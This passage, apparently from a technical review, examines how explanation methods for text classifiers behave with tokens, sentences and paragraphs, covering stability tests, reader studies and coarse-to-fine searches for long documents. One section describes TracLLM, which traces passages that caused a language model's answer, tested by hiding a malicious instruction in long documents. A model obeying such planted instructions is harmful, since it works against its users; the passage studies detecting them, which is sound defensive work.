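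The retraining test assumes that two classifiers with the same predictions also reach them in the same way. If they don't, faithful explanations of the two should differ. The assumption is weakest for the medical abstracts, where the two versions gave the same prediction only 80% to 91% of the time. SHAP explains whichever class a classifier predicts, so some of the disagreement between explanations comes from explaining different classes.

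The untrained classifiers were also only partly random, because only the layers on top of the transformer were randomized. The untrained DistilBERT classified about 20% of the film reviews correctly. Random guessing would get about half right, so the model could still tell the two groups apart but had mostly swapped their labels. On Wikipedia articles, the untrained DistilRoBERTa happened to agree with the trained version 97% of the time. A faithful explanation could reasonably pick out many of the same units in both versions, but that overlap counts as a failure in the test.

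### How much overlap chance produces

A quarter of eight sentences is two, while a quarter of 200 tokens is 50. Complete overlap and no overlap are both much more likely with two items than with 50. The table shows what happens if two explanations rank the units at random.

| Units in the text | Units in the top quarter | Chance of identical lists | Chance of no shared unit | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
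| 4 sentences | 1 | 25% | 75% | 0 |
| 8 sentences | 2 | 3.6% | 54% | 0 |
| 12 sentences | 3 | 0.5% | 38% | 0.20 |
| 200 tokens | 50 | almost 0 | below 0.00001% | about 0.14 |

This matters most for the untrained-model test. With random rankings of an eight-sentence text, sentences would beat tokens by about 14 points, though neither explanation contained any information. The six negative differences for film reviews and medical abstracts lie between −5 and −17, so chance could account for much of them. For BERT on film reviews, the trained and untrained versions shared no top sentence in 49% of cases, close to the 54% expected from random rankings of eight sentences. They shared no top token in 8% of cases. Random token rankings of a text of ordinary length would almost always share at least one top token, so some of the token rankings must have been nearly opposite, even though the 8% looks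 worse for tokens.

Chance can't explain the retraining results for film reviews. The two BERT versions picked identical top sentences in 53% of the reviews, while random rankings of ten sentences would do so in about 1% or 2%. The size of the difference between sentence and token scores is still hard to interpret. With two top sentences, the overlap can only be 0, 1/3 or 1, so replacing one sentence lowers a perfect score to 0.33. Token explanations almost never overlap perfectly, but replacing one of 50 top tokens lowers a perfect score only to 0.96.

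The coarse scale may also have contributed to the reversal on Wikipedia. If the classifiers read about 20 sentences, the top quarter contains five, and the two versions must agree on all five for a perfect overlap. Promotional tone is probably spread over many sentences of an article, so those sentences would have similar scores and small changes could reorder them.

One remedy is to subtract the overlap expected by chance:

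corrected overlap = (J − J by chance) / (1 − J by chance)

This puts random rankings at 0 on average and identical ones at 1, however many units there are. It would still not show whether stability depends on sentence boundaries or only on the number of units. To test that, the program could cut each review into ten blocks of equal length, ignoring punctuation. If the blocks were as stable as the sentences, the stability would come from having ten units.

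### Why repeated runs agree

Sentence explanations have their largest and most consistent advantage in the repeated-run test, mostly because of the number of samples. A ten-sentence review has 1,024 possible subsets of sentences, and SHAP used 2,068 altered texts. Even with repeats, SHAP scores a large share of the subsets, so little varies between runs. With 232 words as units, it would have about 2,500 altered texts to estimate 232 unknowns, and subword tokens would add more unknowns.

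When a text has two or three top sentences, a difference of 62 to 67 points is possible only if the sentence overlap is 1. So in a typical film review, at least half the pairs of runs probably agreed completely on the top sentences but shared only about half of the top tokens. The gain is smaller for Wikipedia articles, where sampling noise returns because twenty sentences have over a million subsets.

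Whatever its cause, this stability helps users who can call the classifier only a fixed number of times. But the comparison doesn't show that token explanations are inherently unstable, since more altered texts would reduce their noise too. Agreement between runs also doesn't make an explanation faithful, because a program that always chose the first two sentences would be perfectly stable regardless of how the classifier worked.

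Sentence explanations lose their stability advantage when their scores are sums of token scores. When Zafar and colleagues computed sentence scores this way, the sentence rankings varied more between runs than the token rankings in 8 of the 12 settings, and equally in one. On Wikipedia articles with BERT, the difference changed from +12 to −17. The sum includes every token's sampling error, as with LIME's word scores on QUACKIE. Two programs that highlight sentences in the same format can therefore differ greatly in stability.

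Under retraining, summed scores did better than token scores in 8 of 12 settings, as did direct scores. The paper also tested Integrated Gradients, which uses the network's internals to measure how the output responds as the input changes gradually from a blank text to the real one. It can't score a sentence by removing it, so its sentence scores are always sums of token scores. These sums were more stable than its token scores under retraining in most settings, but did worse in 10 of 12 with the untrained classifier.

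A separate measure in the appendix favours tokens. The program removes units in order of importance until the prediction changes and records how much of the text it removed. For BERT on film reviews, this was 15% with tokens and 61% with sentences. The share was smaller with tokens in all 12 settings. This is partly unavoidable, because removing a sentence also removes its unimportant words. Zafar and colleagues suggest that another reason is evidence repeated throughout a review, which may require removing nearly every sentence before the prediction changes.

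The same measure does allow a fair comparison of the two kinds of sentence score, since both remove sentences. In all 12 settings, less text had to be removed with direct scores than with summed ones, for example 50% against 67% for RoBERTa on Wikipedia articles. This is the paper's best evidence for removing whole sentences if the reader will see sentences.

### Readers with and without highlights

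Zafar and colleagues also recruited readers through the crowdsourcing site Toloka. Each reader labelled 50 film reviews as positive or negative, or 50 Wikipedia extracts as promotional or neutral. One group saw plain text, one saw highlighted words, and one saw highlighted sentences. The highlights came from BERT's explanations and covered 10% of each text.

The readers had to give the true label rather than predict BERT's output, but the two tasks were nearly the same because BERT was usually right (92% and 94%). The table gives the readers' accuracy, their average time for all 50 texts, and the number of readers, which is inferred from the number of answers.

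| Texts and highlights | Readers | Accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Film reviews** | | | |
| None | 15 | 0.87 | 35 |
| Tokens | 13 | 0.80 | 35 |
| Sentences | 15 | 0.84 | 35 |
| **Wikipedia extracts** | | | |
| None | 12 | 0.62 | 38 |
| Tokens | 12 | 0.61 | 52 |
| Sentences | 15 | 0.65 | 34 |

Sentence highlights beat token highlights by four percentage points on both tasks. The paper calls the improvement significant, but neither difference meets its own significance threshold, which it lowers from 0.05 to 0.017 because it compares three groups in pairs. The p-value for the difference between tokens and sentences is 0.03 on film reviews and 0.10 on Wikipedia extracts.

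On film reviews, readers were most accurate without highlights. The three groups differ significantly overall (p = 0.001), mainly because readers with token highlights were less accurate than readers with plain text. On Wikipedia extracts, the overall difference isn't significant (p = 0.19).

These p-values are probably also too low, because the tests treat the 2,150 answers about film reviews as independent when only about 43 people gave them. One careless or unusually good reader affects 50 answers. Even if the answers were independent, a study would need roughly 1,900 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.80 and 0.84 at the stricter threshold, and about 3,000 per group for the difference on Wikipedia extracts. The groups in this study had between 600 and 750.

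The time difference on Wikipedia extracts is more striking. Readers with token highlights took 18 minutes longer than readers with sentence highlights. But times varied widely within each group, and if the reported spreads are between readers, the difference is about 1.9 times its standard error. The paper also combines accuracy and speed into bits of correct information per second. On Wikipedia extracts, sentences score more than twice as high as tokens on this measure (0.0018 against 0.0007), but the spread in each group is about as large as that group's average.

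The two kinds of highlight also differed in layout, not only in unit. Subword scores were averaged into word scores, so readers in the token group saw whole words highlighted. In the sentence group, the program cut highlights off at 10% of the text. That is the length of an average sentence in a ten-sentence review, so many readers will have seen one sentence or just the beginning of one. The study therefore comes closer to comparing one continuous highlight with the same amount of highlighting scattered across the review. Highlighting the best run of 23 adjacent words might have helped readers as much as the sentence highlights did.

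It is unclear why highlights lowered accuracy on film reviews. The task was easy, and a few coloured words may have distracted readers from the overall judgement. *HoT* (2025), which studies highlights in language models' answers, cites an earlier finding that good highlights save time in classification tasks but poor ones make readers less accurate. In its own experiment, highlights let people check an answer about 15 seconds faster but also made them more likely to believe it was right.

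### Coloured words are not read one at a time

Some of the difficulty with token highlights may come from how people read colours. Besides the effect of word length described in the first section, Schuff and colleagues found that readers gave lower importance ratings to words in longer sentences and higher ratings to words with strong positive or negative meanings. Readers also judged each colour relative to the others in the sentence, so the same shade could make a word seem more or less important depending on the colours around it.

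Their comments show how this happens. One participant saw a full stop coloured red, could not think why it would matter, and gave it a 3 out of 7. The explanation already contained the answer to the question, but the participant's rating was partly based on what seemed sensible. Another participant objected to a highlight on "it" because the word means nothing outside the phrase "care of it", which is a complaint about the choice of unit.

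The effect of word length appeared again in a German study with 25 people and in an English study with 60 people that used scores from a real classifier. Bar charts remedied this effect but left most of the others in place, including the effect of comparison with other words in the sentence.

Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at the effect of adjacent words in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*. Participants saw 150 Wikipedia sentences with coloured words and rated how important one word in each had been to a fact-checking model. For example, they might rate "York" in a sentence about a company in New York. If readers took each colour at face value, the colour of "New" would not affect their rating of "York".

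A neighbouring word's colour changed how important a word seemed, and the direction depended on whether the two words formed a phrase. In an experiment with random scores, whose analysis included 64 people, a strongly coloured word such as "New" made the next word in the same phrase, "York", seem more important. When the neighbours were unrelated, a strongly coloured word made the one beside it seem less important by contrast.

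A second experiment with 36 people used SHAP scores instead. Neighbouring words again influenced the ratings, and phrases again behaved differently from unrelated words. This time, the influence inside phrases came from the word on the right, and it raised or lowered the rating depending on the word's own score. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this is because SHAP scores of neighbouring words are related to each other. The exact pattern therefore varies too much to correct for in advance.

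These results are a good reason to give a phrase one score if its words belong together, since readers will partly merge the words' scores anyway. But neither study tested units longer than a word, so the results do not establish that readers would interpret a phrase's score correctly. A highlighted phrase or sentence also covers a larger area than a word, and the effect of word length suggests that area alone can make something look important.

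### Recent reader studies that vary the unit

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of a fake-review detector, the great majority of participants also judged word highlights negatively. One wanted a short note beside each highlight explaining its relevance. The alternative was a prose explanation, so the result doesn't show which size of highlight readers prefer.

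In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the highlighted unit. They coloured parts of a chatbot's answer by how well each part agreed with a source text, colouring each term separately in one version and each phrase in the other. In each of two experiments, 104 IBM employees rated on a seven-point scale how much they trusted the system and how easy it was to check the answer.

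| Rating | Experiment 1, terms | Experiment 1, phrases | Experiment 2, terms | Experiment 2, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.54 | 3.25 | 3.15 | 3.53 |
| Ease of checking | no clear difference | no clear difference | 4.08 | 4.71 |

Participants' trust was higher with terms in the first experiment and with phrases in the second, and both differences are statistically significant. Ratings of ease were also inconsistent. The answer in the first experiment contained 10 marked terms, while those in the second contained 17 and 39, and Do and colleagues suggest that the amount of colour may explain the inconsistency. If it does, the best unit depends on the length of the text, and words become less practical as the number of highlights grows. Participants preferred phrases in both experiments, with 53% choosing phrases and 27% choosing terms in the first.

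People's ratings of trust and ease can differ from their behavior. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people difficult medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. The display showed the model's uncertainty for each word, for each step of its reasoning, for the whole answer, or not at all. People who saw uncertainty for each word agreed with the model more often than people who saw none (73% against 67%). People who saw it for each reasoning step clicked on fewer of the links provided for checking.

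Accuracy was 66% without an uncertainty display and between 62% and 65% with one, and the differences were not significant. People behaved differently depending on the unit, but they weren't right more often. Each level also had its own method of calculating uncertainty and its own display (coloured words, a diagram of the argument, or a bar), so the changes in behaviour can't be attributed to the unit alone. Both this study and the IBM experiments concern the reliability of a model's output, and people may use highlights differently when they want to know which part of an input drove a classification.

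Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, come closer to that purpose, but use a language model in place of human readers. Their method removes parts of a passage to find what a question-answering model relied on. GPT-5-mini then predicts that model's answer to another question about the same passage, with or without the explanation. Across three models and 1,204 question pairs, naming the most important sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by an average of 13.8 percentage points, while naming the most important token lowered it by 0.3.

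Adding the sentence's top tokens to the explanation reduced GPT-5-mini's gain to 8.6 points. In a second test, Hong and Roth trained smaller models on the explanations, and the advantages of the different formats largely did not carry over. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) adds that language models used in place of readers can bypass the explanation, so they may not reliably show whether a person would learn more from a sentence than from a word.

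## Long documents: large blocks first, smaller units after

A film review of ten sentences has only 1,024 subsets of sentences, so a program can test all of them. A contract, medical record or annual report may have hundreds of sentences, and then even scoring sentences takes a lot of computation. Programs for long documents therefore often score large blocks first and divide only the highest-scoring ones.

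### What a 4,000-word document costs

Suppose a user wants to explain a classifier's label for a 4,000-word report with 40 paragraphs, each containing five 20-word sentences. The report might contain about 1,200 distinct words and 5,200 subword tokens. The table assumes ten altered texts per unit, a reasonable number for fitting a linear surrogate, and 3.2 seconds per call, the time a transformer took on long clinical notes in an experiment described below.

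| Unit | Number of units | Classifier calls | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subword token | 5,200 | 52,000 | 46 |
| Word occurrence | 4,000 | 40,000 | 36 |
| Word type | 1,200 | 12,000 | 11 |
| Sentence | 200 | 2,000 | 1.8 |
| Paragraph | 40 | 400 | 0.4 |

Faster classifiers shrink the last column but not the ratios between the rows.

A coarse-to-fine search first scores the 40 paragraphs. It then splits the best three into their 15 sentences and scores these with the other 37 paragraphs, for 52 units. Finally, it splits the best three sentences into their 60 words and scores the resulting 109 units of mixed size. The three rounds score 201 units and take 2,010 calls. Scoring every sentence once would take about as many calls, but this search also gives the user word scores where they seem to matter most.

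LIME's default of 5,000 altered texts gives this report about four per word type, or 1.25 per word occurrence. The theoretical guarantee doesn't help choose a better number, because the number it requires grows with the ninth power of the number of word types. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) explained predictions by BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT using between 1,000 and 7,000 altered texts, and compared the results with the explanation from the default 5,000. The average similarity was 84% and 82% on two collections of shorter texts, but only 71.5% on IMDB film reviews. With fewer than 4,000 altered texts per IMDB review, even a small change in the number produced a very different explanation.

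Each new setting also used a new random draw, so these figures reflect sampling noise as well as the effect of sample size. Both problems get worse as documents get longer, and the invented report is about 17 times as long as an average IMDB review.

A classifier may process only part of a long document, which is worth checking before choosing a unit. A BERT classifier limited to 512 tokens processes only about the first tenth of the report, so the rest needs no scores. But if the program deletes a sentence from that first tenth, text from past the limit enters the input, and the score partly measures the effect of the new text. Replacing each removed token with a mask symbol prevents this.

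Other classifiers cut a long document into overlapping windows and output the highest probability from any window. If two windows contain strong evidence, removing the evidence from one hardly changes the maximum.

### Random blocks of clinical notes

*Extend and Explain* (Stremmel, Hill and colleagues, 2022) explains the predictions of a classifier that processes the whole document. The classifier is a version of Big Bird, a transformer in which most tokens attend only to nearby tokens, a few shared ones and some random ones. This saves enough memory to process 32,768 tokens at once. The classifier predicts which of 50 common medical codes apply to a discharge summary, which a doctor writes at the end of a hospital stay. The median summary has 1,430 tokens.

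Their method, the Masked Sampling Procedure (MSP), cuts the text into blocks of ten subword tokens. For each altered text, it masks every block independently with probability P, which is 0.1 in the main experiment. In a median summary, about 14 of the 143 blocks disappear each time. The score of block i is

score(i) = average output when block i is kept − average output when block i is masked

To mask each block about J times, the program needs J/P altered texts. Stremmel and colleagues set J to 100, which gives 1,000 calls for a document of any length.

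Each block also gets a p-value. The program repeatedly resamples, with replacement, the results recorded when the block was masked, and compares each sample's average with the average over all altered texts. A low p-value means that masking this block lowers the probability more than masking a typical block. The test does not correct for the number of blocks, so if none of the 143 mattered, about seven would still have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The examples in the paper all have p-values below 0.001, so this is mainly a problem for borderline blocks.

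One of these example blocks contains "nstemi", an abbreviation for a type of heart attack, and masking the block lowered the probability of the matching diagnosis, "subendocardial infarction", by 0.42. Another contains "amiodarone", a drug that doctors prescribe mostly for atrial fibrillation, and masking the block lowered the probability of that diagnosis by 0.19. The blocks don't follow sentence boundaries, and one begins with the fragment "al". Stremmel and colleagues note that users could define blocks by punctuation or paragraphs instead.

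#### What the physicians rated

Two clinicians judged whether each block was informative for making a particular diagnosis, without knowing which method had selected the block. They rated 400 block-diagnosis pairs from MSP, 400 from SOC (the Sampling and Occlusion algorithm, which pads one phrase at a time while varying the words around it) and 400 chosen at random.

| Blocks chosen by | Informative, reviewer 1 | Informative, reviewer 2 |
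|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 7 of 400 | 10 of 400 |
| SOC | 41 of 400 | 45 of 400 |
| MSP | 72 of 400 | 75 of 400 |

MSP found about 1.7 times as many informative blocks as SOC, and the clinicians agreed on 96% of the pairs. But MSP explained 20 summaries and SOC explained 20 different ones, so part of the gap may come from differences between the documents. The 400 pairs for each method also come from only 20 patients' notes, so the reported significance is overstated.

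The clinicians found that more than 80% of the blocks MSP ranked in the top five for a diagnosis were uninformative. As with other human ratings, this doesn't show that MSP is wrong about the classifier, since a hospital's standard phrases may predict a diagnosis without being medical evidence for it.

#### Speed and its price

SOC took 17.8 hours per summary on average and MSP took 0.89, so MSP was 20 times faster in the setting that the clinicians rated. The paper's headline speedup of up to 100 times comes from raising P to 0.5, which cuts the number of calls to 200 and the time to 0.18 hours.

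In a separate trial, one clinician rated 117 blocks for each of several values of P. The share of informative blocks was 30% at 0.1, 23% at 0.3, 22% at 0.5 and 9% at 0.9, compared with 5% for random blocks. Stremmel and colleagues suggest that masking less text isolates each block's effect better. The number of calls offers another explanation. They kept the number of times each block was masked at 1,000, so P = 0.1 used 10,000 calls and P = 0.5 used only 2,000. If the effects e(j) of the blocks simply add up, the sampling error of a block's score is roughly

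standard error ≈ √( Σ e(j)² / N )

where N is the number of calls. P does not appear in the formula, so the difference in N alone would make the scores at 0.5 more than twice as noisy as those at 0.1. With 117 blocks per setting, the difference between 30% and 22% could also be chance.

By the same formula, the number of calls does not depend on the document's length when the extra paragraphs don't affect the output, because they add nothing to the sum. If a document is twice as long and contains twice as much evidence, the sum doubles, and the program needs twice as many calls for the same precision. A longer document also has more blocks that can reach the top of the list by luck.

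MSP can also score pairs of blocks. It needs 10,000 calls to mask a given pair together 100 times at P = 0.1. By Stremmel and colleagues' count, SOC would need 100 million for a document of 1,000 tokens. In 15 summaries, they looked for pairs whose joint score exceeded the sum of the two separate scores. The blocks in these pairs were a median of 490 tokens apart, which is close to what random pairs would produce. Two positions chosen at random in a 1,430-token text are a median of about 420 tokens apart, and longer summaries, which contribute more pairs, would raise that figure. The distances are therefore weak evidence for their view that Big Bird combines distant information. With about 10,000 pairs per summary, many joint scores will also exceed the sum through noise alone.

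### From sentences to phrases with MExGen

MSP uses one block size throughout. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe MExGen, which changes the block size as it goes. They designed it for language models that write text and tested it on summarisation and question answering, not on classification. Because these models output text instead of a class probability, MExGen first turns the output into a number. If the model's token probabilities are available, this number is the average log probability of the original answer's tokens. Otherwise, it measures how similar the new answer is to the original. For a classifier, the average log probability would be the log probability of the predicted class, so the search would work unchanged.

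MExGen can start from paragraphs, retrieved documents or sentences. It divides sentences into phrases using a dependency parse, a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. Starting at the root, it turns each branch of at most ten words into a phrase and divides longer branches again. This leaves some isolated words, so a second pass joins nouns with their modifiers and attaches words like "to" and "and" to their neighbours. Users can exclude units such as punctuation or the question in a question-answering prompt.

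In one of the paper's examples, the question is where Beyoncé was born, and the source text is a short biography. MExGen keeps the first sentence, about her profession, as one unit. It splits the second into "Born", "and", "raised", "in Houston" and a clause about becoming famous. The list of scores therefore mixes one whole sentence with several shorter pieces.

The rule for choosing what to split rescales the scores a(i) so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1:

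ψ(i) = 2 × [a(i) − lowest score] / [highest score − lowest score] − 1

For the smallest summarisation model, MExGen splits a sentence if it is among the top three and its ψ is at least about 1/3. With larger models, it splits the top quarter of sentences without a threshold. In question answering, it splits only the top sentence, into words.

#### Few units removed at a time

Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculate the scores in three ways. The simplest is leave-one-out. L-SHAP computes a Shapley-style average but removes only units close to the one it is scoring. C-LIME fits a linear surrogate as LIME does, but it removes at most two or three units at once and uses five to ten altered texts per unit. Removing so few units keeps the altered texts close to the original, as GUTEK's sampling also does.

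To measure fidelity, they removed the units with the highest scores per token until 20% of the text was gone, and recorded how far the output moved from the original answer. The table gives the area under the resulting curve. Higher values are better, but they are comparable only within the same row.

| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | SHAP's partition explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
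| XSUM (news summaries), DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| XSUM, Llama 3 8B | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries), DistilBART | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Llama 3 8B | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| SQuAD (questions), Flan-T5-Large | 62.7 | 61.1 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
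| SQuAD, Llama 3 8B | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

MExGen beats the partition explainer in seven of eight rows, even though the partition explainer had at least as many calls. Leave-one-out is never more than 2.5 points behind the best version, so most of the lead comes from the choice of units and the refinement rather than from a more elaborate calculation. The table can't show whether leave-one-out picks the right sentences to split, because all three versions use it for that step with Flan-UL2 and Llama 3.

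MExGen loses in only one row. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that the partition explainer benefits there from removing larger parts of the text at once, which would make sense if the articles state their main facts several times.

They also ran Captum's version of LIME on DistilBART and XSUM with the same units and number of calls, and C-LIME's curve was clearly higher. The GUTEK experiments had no such comparison of different sampling with equal units, and this result favours removing only a few units at a time. However, Captum's LIME kept its own default regression settings, so sampling may not explain the whole difference. The test also removes only the top 20% of a text, which suits a method fitted to small removals.

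The test documents are news articles and, for SQuAD, single paragraphs. The test includes neither long-document classification nor documents of several thousand words, the cases where a coarse first step saves the most.

#### What readers preferred

The first version of the paper (2024) gives more detail on a survey in which 88 machine-learning practitioners from one company compared explanations of news summaries. Participants chose the mixed display of sentences and phrases 56% of the time and sentences alone 44% of the time, a difference that is not statistically significant. They also perceived no significant difference in fidelity between C-LIME and the partition explainer (p = 0.57), although the automated test found a clear difference on the same model and dataset.

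Users may care more about being able to choose the units themselves. *CafGa* (Boyle, 2025) presents a tool that lets people group the words of a text before the program scores the groups. Participants in its user study rated the resulting explanations as more useful than those from MExGen and the partition explainer. A person who knows that a contract's third clause is boilerplate can avoid having the program score it. But people may also feel more positive about an explanation when they chose its units, whether or not it is more faithful.

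### Repeated halving in TracLLM

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) applies coarse-to-fine search to much longer inputs. It looks for the K passages that caused a language model's answer, for instance after an attacker has hidden an instruction in a document. The program divides the text into halves, quarters and so on until it has more than K groups. It then scores the groups, keeps the best K, and cuts each of those in half. It repeats this until every group holds a single passage.

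With K = 5, the search would begin the 4,000-word report with eight groups of five paragraphs. If it estimates Shapley values from five random orders, each round takes at most 50 calls. Reaching single sentences takes six rounds and about 290 calls, compared with 1,000 for scoring all 200 sentences directly. Reaching single words takes ten rounds and about 490 calls, compared with 20,000 for scoring every word directly. The search saves almost no calls when the units are the 40 paragraphs.

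TracLLM drops the text it doesn't select, whereas MExGen leaves it in place and so still computes its later scores on the full document. Dropping text means that each round of TracLLM takes less compute than the last, but it computes its final scores on a handful of passages without their surroundings.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B with documents averaging about 10,600 to 18,400 words. They inserted the same malicious instruction at five random places and cut each document into 100-word passages. The table gives the share of affected passages that each method found and the average time per document in seconds.

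| Method | MuSiQue, found | Seconds | NarrativeQA, found | Seconds | QMSum, found | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.13 | 192 | 0.18 | 464 | 0.15 | 182 |
| Shapley values, five orders | 0.55 | 456 | 0.63 | 1,043 | 0.62 | 418 |
| ContextCite (500 altered texts) | 0.60 | 411 | 0.69 | 648 | 0.70 | 362 |
| Each passage alone | 0.77 | 4 | 0.83 | 5 | 0.77 | 4 |
| TracLLM | 0.77 | 404 | 0.84 | 645 | 0.77 | 359 |

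At least 94% of the passages that TracLLM returned were correct. It probably missed some other correct passages only because it returns a fixed number, while an instruction that crosses a passage boundary affects two passages.

The method in the second-to-last row deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Showing the model one passage at a time and measuring the probability of the original answer worked as well as TracLLM and took about 1% as long. In a second test, with five false texts among 50 retrieved ones, TracLLM scored only 0.02 to 0.03 higher. TracLLM's final score is the maximum over several scoring methods, which can include this one, so this method may account for part of TracLLM's success.

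Scoring each passage alone takes little compute because the inputs are short. For the invented report, scoring the 40 paragraphs in separate calls processes 4,000 words in total, the same as a single call on the full text, while removing one paragraph at a time processes 156,000 words.

This approach can't find passages that support an answer only in combination. If one passage states that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither alone supports the answer that Alice is taller than Charlie. An isolated paragraph is also an unusual input for a classifier trained on whole documents, so the classifier's output may be weak evidence of the paragraph's role in the full text.

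Asking the language model which passages it used takes only one call, but most text classifiers can't answer such a question, and the answers are less reliable. In Wang and colleagues' test, a model's own citations included only 16% to 22% of the affected passages. Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to rank the units of news articles it had summarised. Its rankings scored lower than C-LIME's on both XSUM (10.5 against 12.7) and CNN/Daily Mail (13.5 against 14.1).

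### Evidence that the first pass misses

A coarse-to-fine search finds important words only if the blocks containing them score well. HEDGE, SHAP's partition explainer, MExGen and TracLLM all work from large spans to small ones, but MExGen and TracLLM never split a low-scoring block. An important sentence can end up in such a block in three common situations.

#### Opposed sentences in one paragraph

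Suppose a classifier adds up evidence, and one paragraph of the report contains a sentence worth +3 and another worth −2.9, so the paragraph scores +0.1. Three other paragraphs each contain a single sentence worth +0.5. The program splits those three and leaves the first one whole, so it never scores the two strongest sentences in the report separately.

The theoretical guarantee for TracLLM does not cover this case. Wang and colleagues prove that the search finds the responsible passages when the answer requires all of them or when any one is enough. In both situations, adding text never makes the answer less likely. TracLLM also averages only about the largest 20% of a passage's effects, so that uninformative combinations don't dilute its score. With opposed evidence, this would make a passage look helpful even if it lowers the output in most combinations.

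MExGen's selection rule has a related gap. If four paragraphs score 0.6, 0.1, 0 and −0.6, their rescaled scores are 1, 0.17, 0 and −1, and only the first passes the threshold of 1/3. The fourth paragraph is not split, although it is the strongest evidence against the prediction. The 2024 version selected sentences by the absolute value of their scores, a rule that would have split this paragraph too. The older rule seems better for classifiers, because users often want to know what nearly changed the prediction.

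A partial remedy is to remove the two halves of each unselected paragraph separately. With 37 such paragraphs, this takes 74 calls and reveals sentences with opposing effects if they lie in different halves.

#### The same evidence in several places

As with duplicate words, removing one copy of a repeated fact changes nothing, which is why leave-one-out did so badly with five copies of an instruction. Random masking helps only if it sometimes removes all the copies. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if at least one of m copies remains and 0 otherwise, and each copy is in a different block. When MSP masks blocks with probability P, a block with one copy scores

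P^(m − 1)

because the block makes a difference only when all the other copies are masked.

| Copies | Leave-one-out | MSP, P = 0.1 | MSP, P = 0.5 | Shapley value | Block shown alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 1 |

With P = 0.1, the setting in the main experiment, MSP can therefore barely detect evidence that appears three or more times. Discharge summaries often name the main diagnosis in several sections, which may be one reason so many of MSP's top blocks were uninformative. If C-LIME removes at most three units at once, a fact contained in four units remains in every altered text.

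When a document repeats the same information, removing larger blocks helps only if the copies are close enough together to fall in one block. A report that states its conclusion in the summary, the main text and the final paragraph spreads the copies too far apart for this to work.

#### Weak evidence throughout the document

Now suppose that each of the 40 paragraphs adds 0.1 to the log-odds of the predicted class and nothing else does. The total is 4, which gives a probability of 0.982. Removing one paragraph lowers it to 0.980, so every paragraph scores 0.002 and sampling noise determines which ones rank highest. MExGen's rescaling hides this because it always sets the highest score to 1, however small it was. The program then splits three arbitrary paragraphs and highlights words in them, although the three paragraphs supply only 7.5% of the evidence.

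Two extra calls can reveal this, one with all the selected paragraphs removed and one with only those paragraphs kept. In this example the probability is 0.976 without them and 0.574 with only them, so most of the evidence must be elsewhere in the document. If the probability stays high both times, the selected paragraphs are sufficient, but the rest of the document repeats what they contribute. The program can then leave them out and run the search again on the remaining text to find the repeated evidence.

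When the evidence really is spread out, dividing the text into smaller units won't make the explanation more informative. A chart of 40 nearly equal paragraph scores, preferably in log-odds, describes the classifier better than a few highlighted words.

### Removing every mention of a name

Removing a word type, meaning every occurrence of a word at once, works well for exact repetition in long documents because it ignores paragraph boundaries. Suppose a report names the company Marlow 60 times across 30 paragraphs, and the classifier has learned to label anything about Marlow as high-risk. Removing one paragraph leaves the name in at least 29 others, so testing paragraphs one at a time doesn't reveal the effect. Deleting every "Marlow" together reveals it in one classifier call.

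A tree of paragraphs, sentences and words can't include a unit like this, whose pieces are scattered over the whole text, so the program has to test such units separately. It doesn't need to test all 1,200 word types, because a paragraph search can miss a word only if the word occurs in several paragraphs. If 100 content words occur in several paragraphs, testing them takes 100 calls.

But deleting a word type removes only exact matches. The report may also refer to Marlow as "the company", "it" or "the Leeds manufacturer". Clinical notes have the same problem with abbreviations. In Stremmel and colleagues' examples, "pna" stands for pneumonia and "nstemi" for a heart attack. If a note contains both "pneumonia" and "pna", deleting only "pneumonia" may barely change the classifier's output. The word would then score close to zero, as a single copy of a repeated sentence does, because the same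 evidence remains elsewhere in the text.

A program that links pronouns and descriptions to the names they refer to could collect all the mentions into one unit, and Captum's templates accept such groups. But if the program misses one mention, the score may again be close to zero, and if it adds a wrong one, the score includes the effect of unrelated text.

Deleting every mention of Marlow also damages dozens of sentences, and the classifier may react to the damage. Replacing "Marlow" with another company's name keeps the sentences intact and tests whether the classifier reacts to this particular name. Removing every sentence about Marlow tests whether the prediction depends on the report's statements about the company. If replacing the name has no effect but removing the sentences has a large one, the classifier is responding to Marlow's conduct as described in the report rather than to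 its name.
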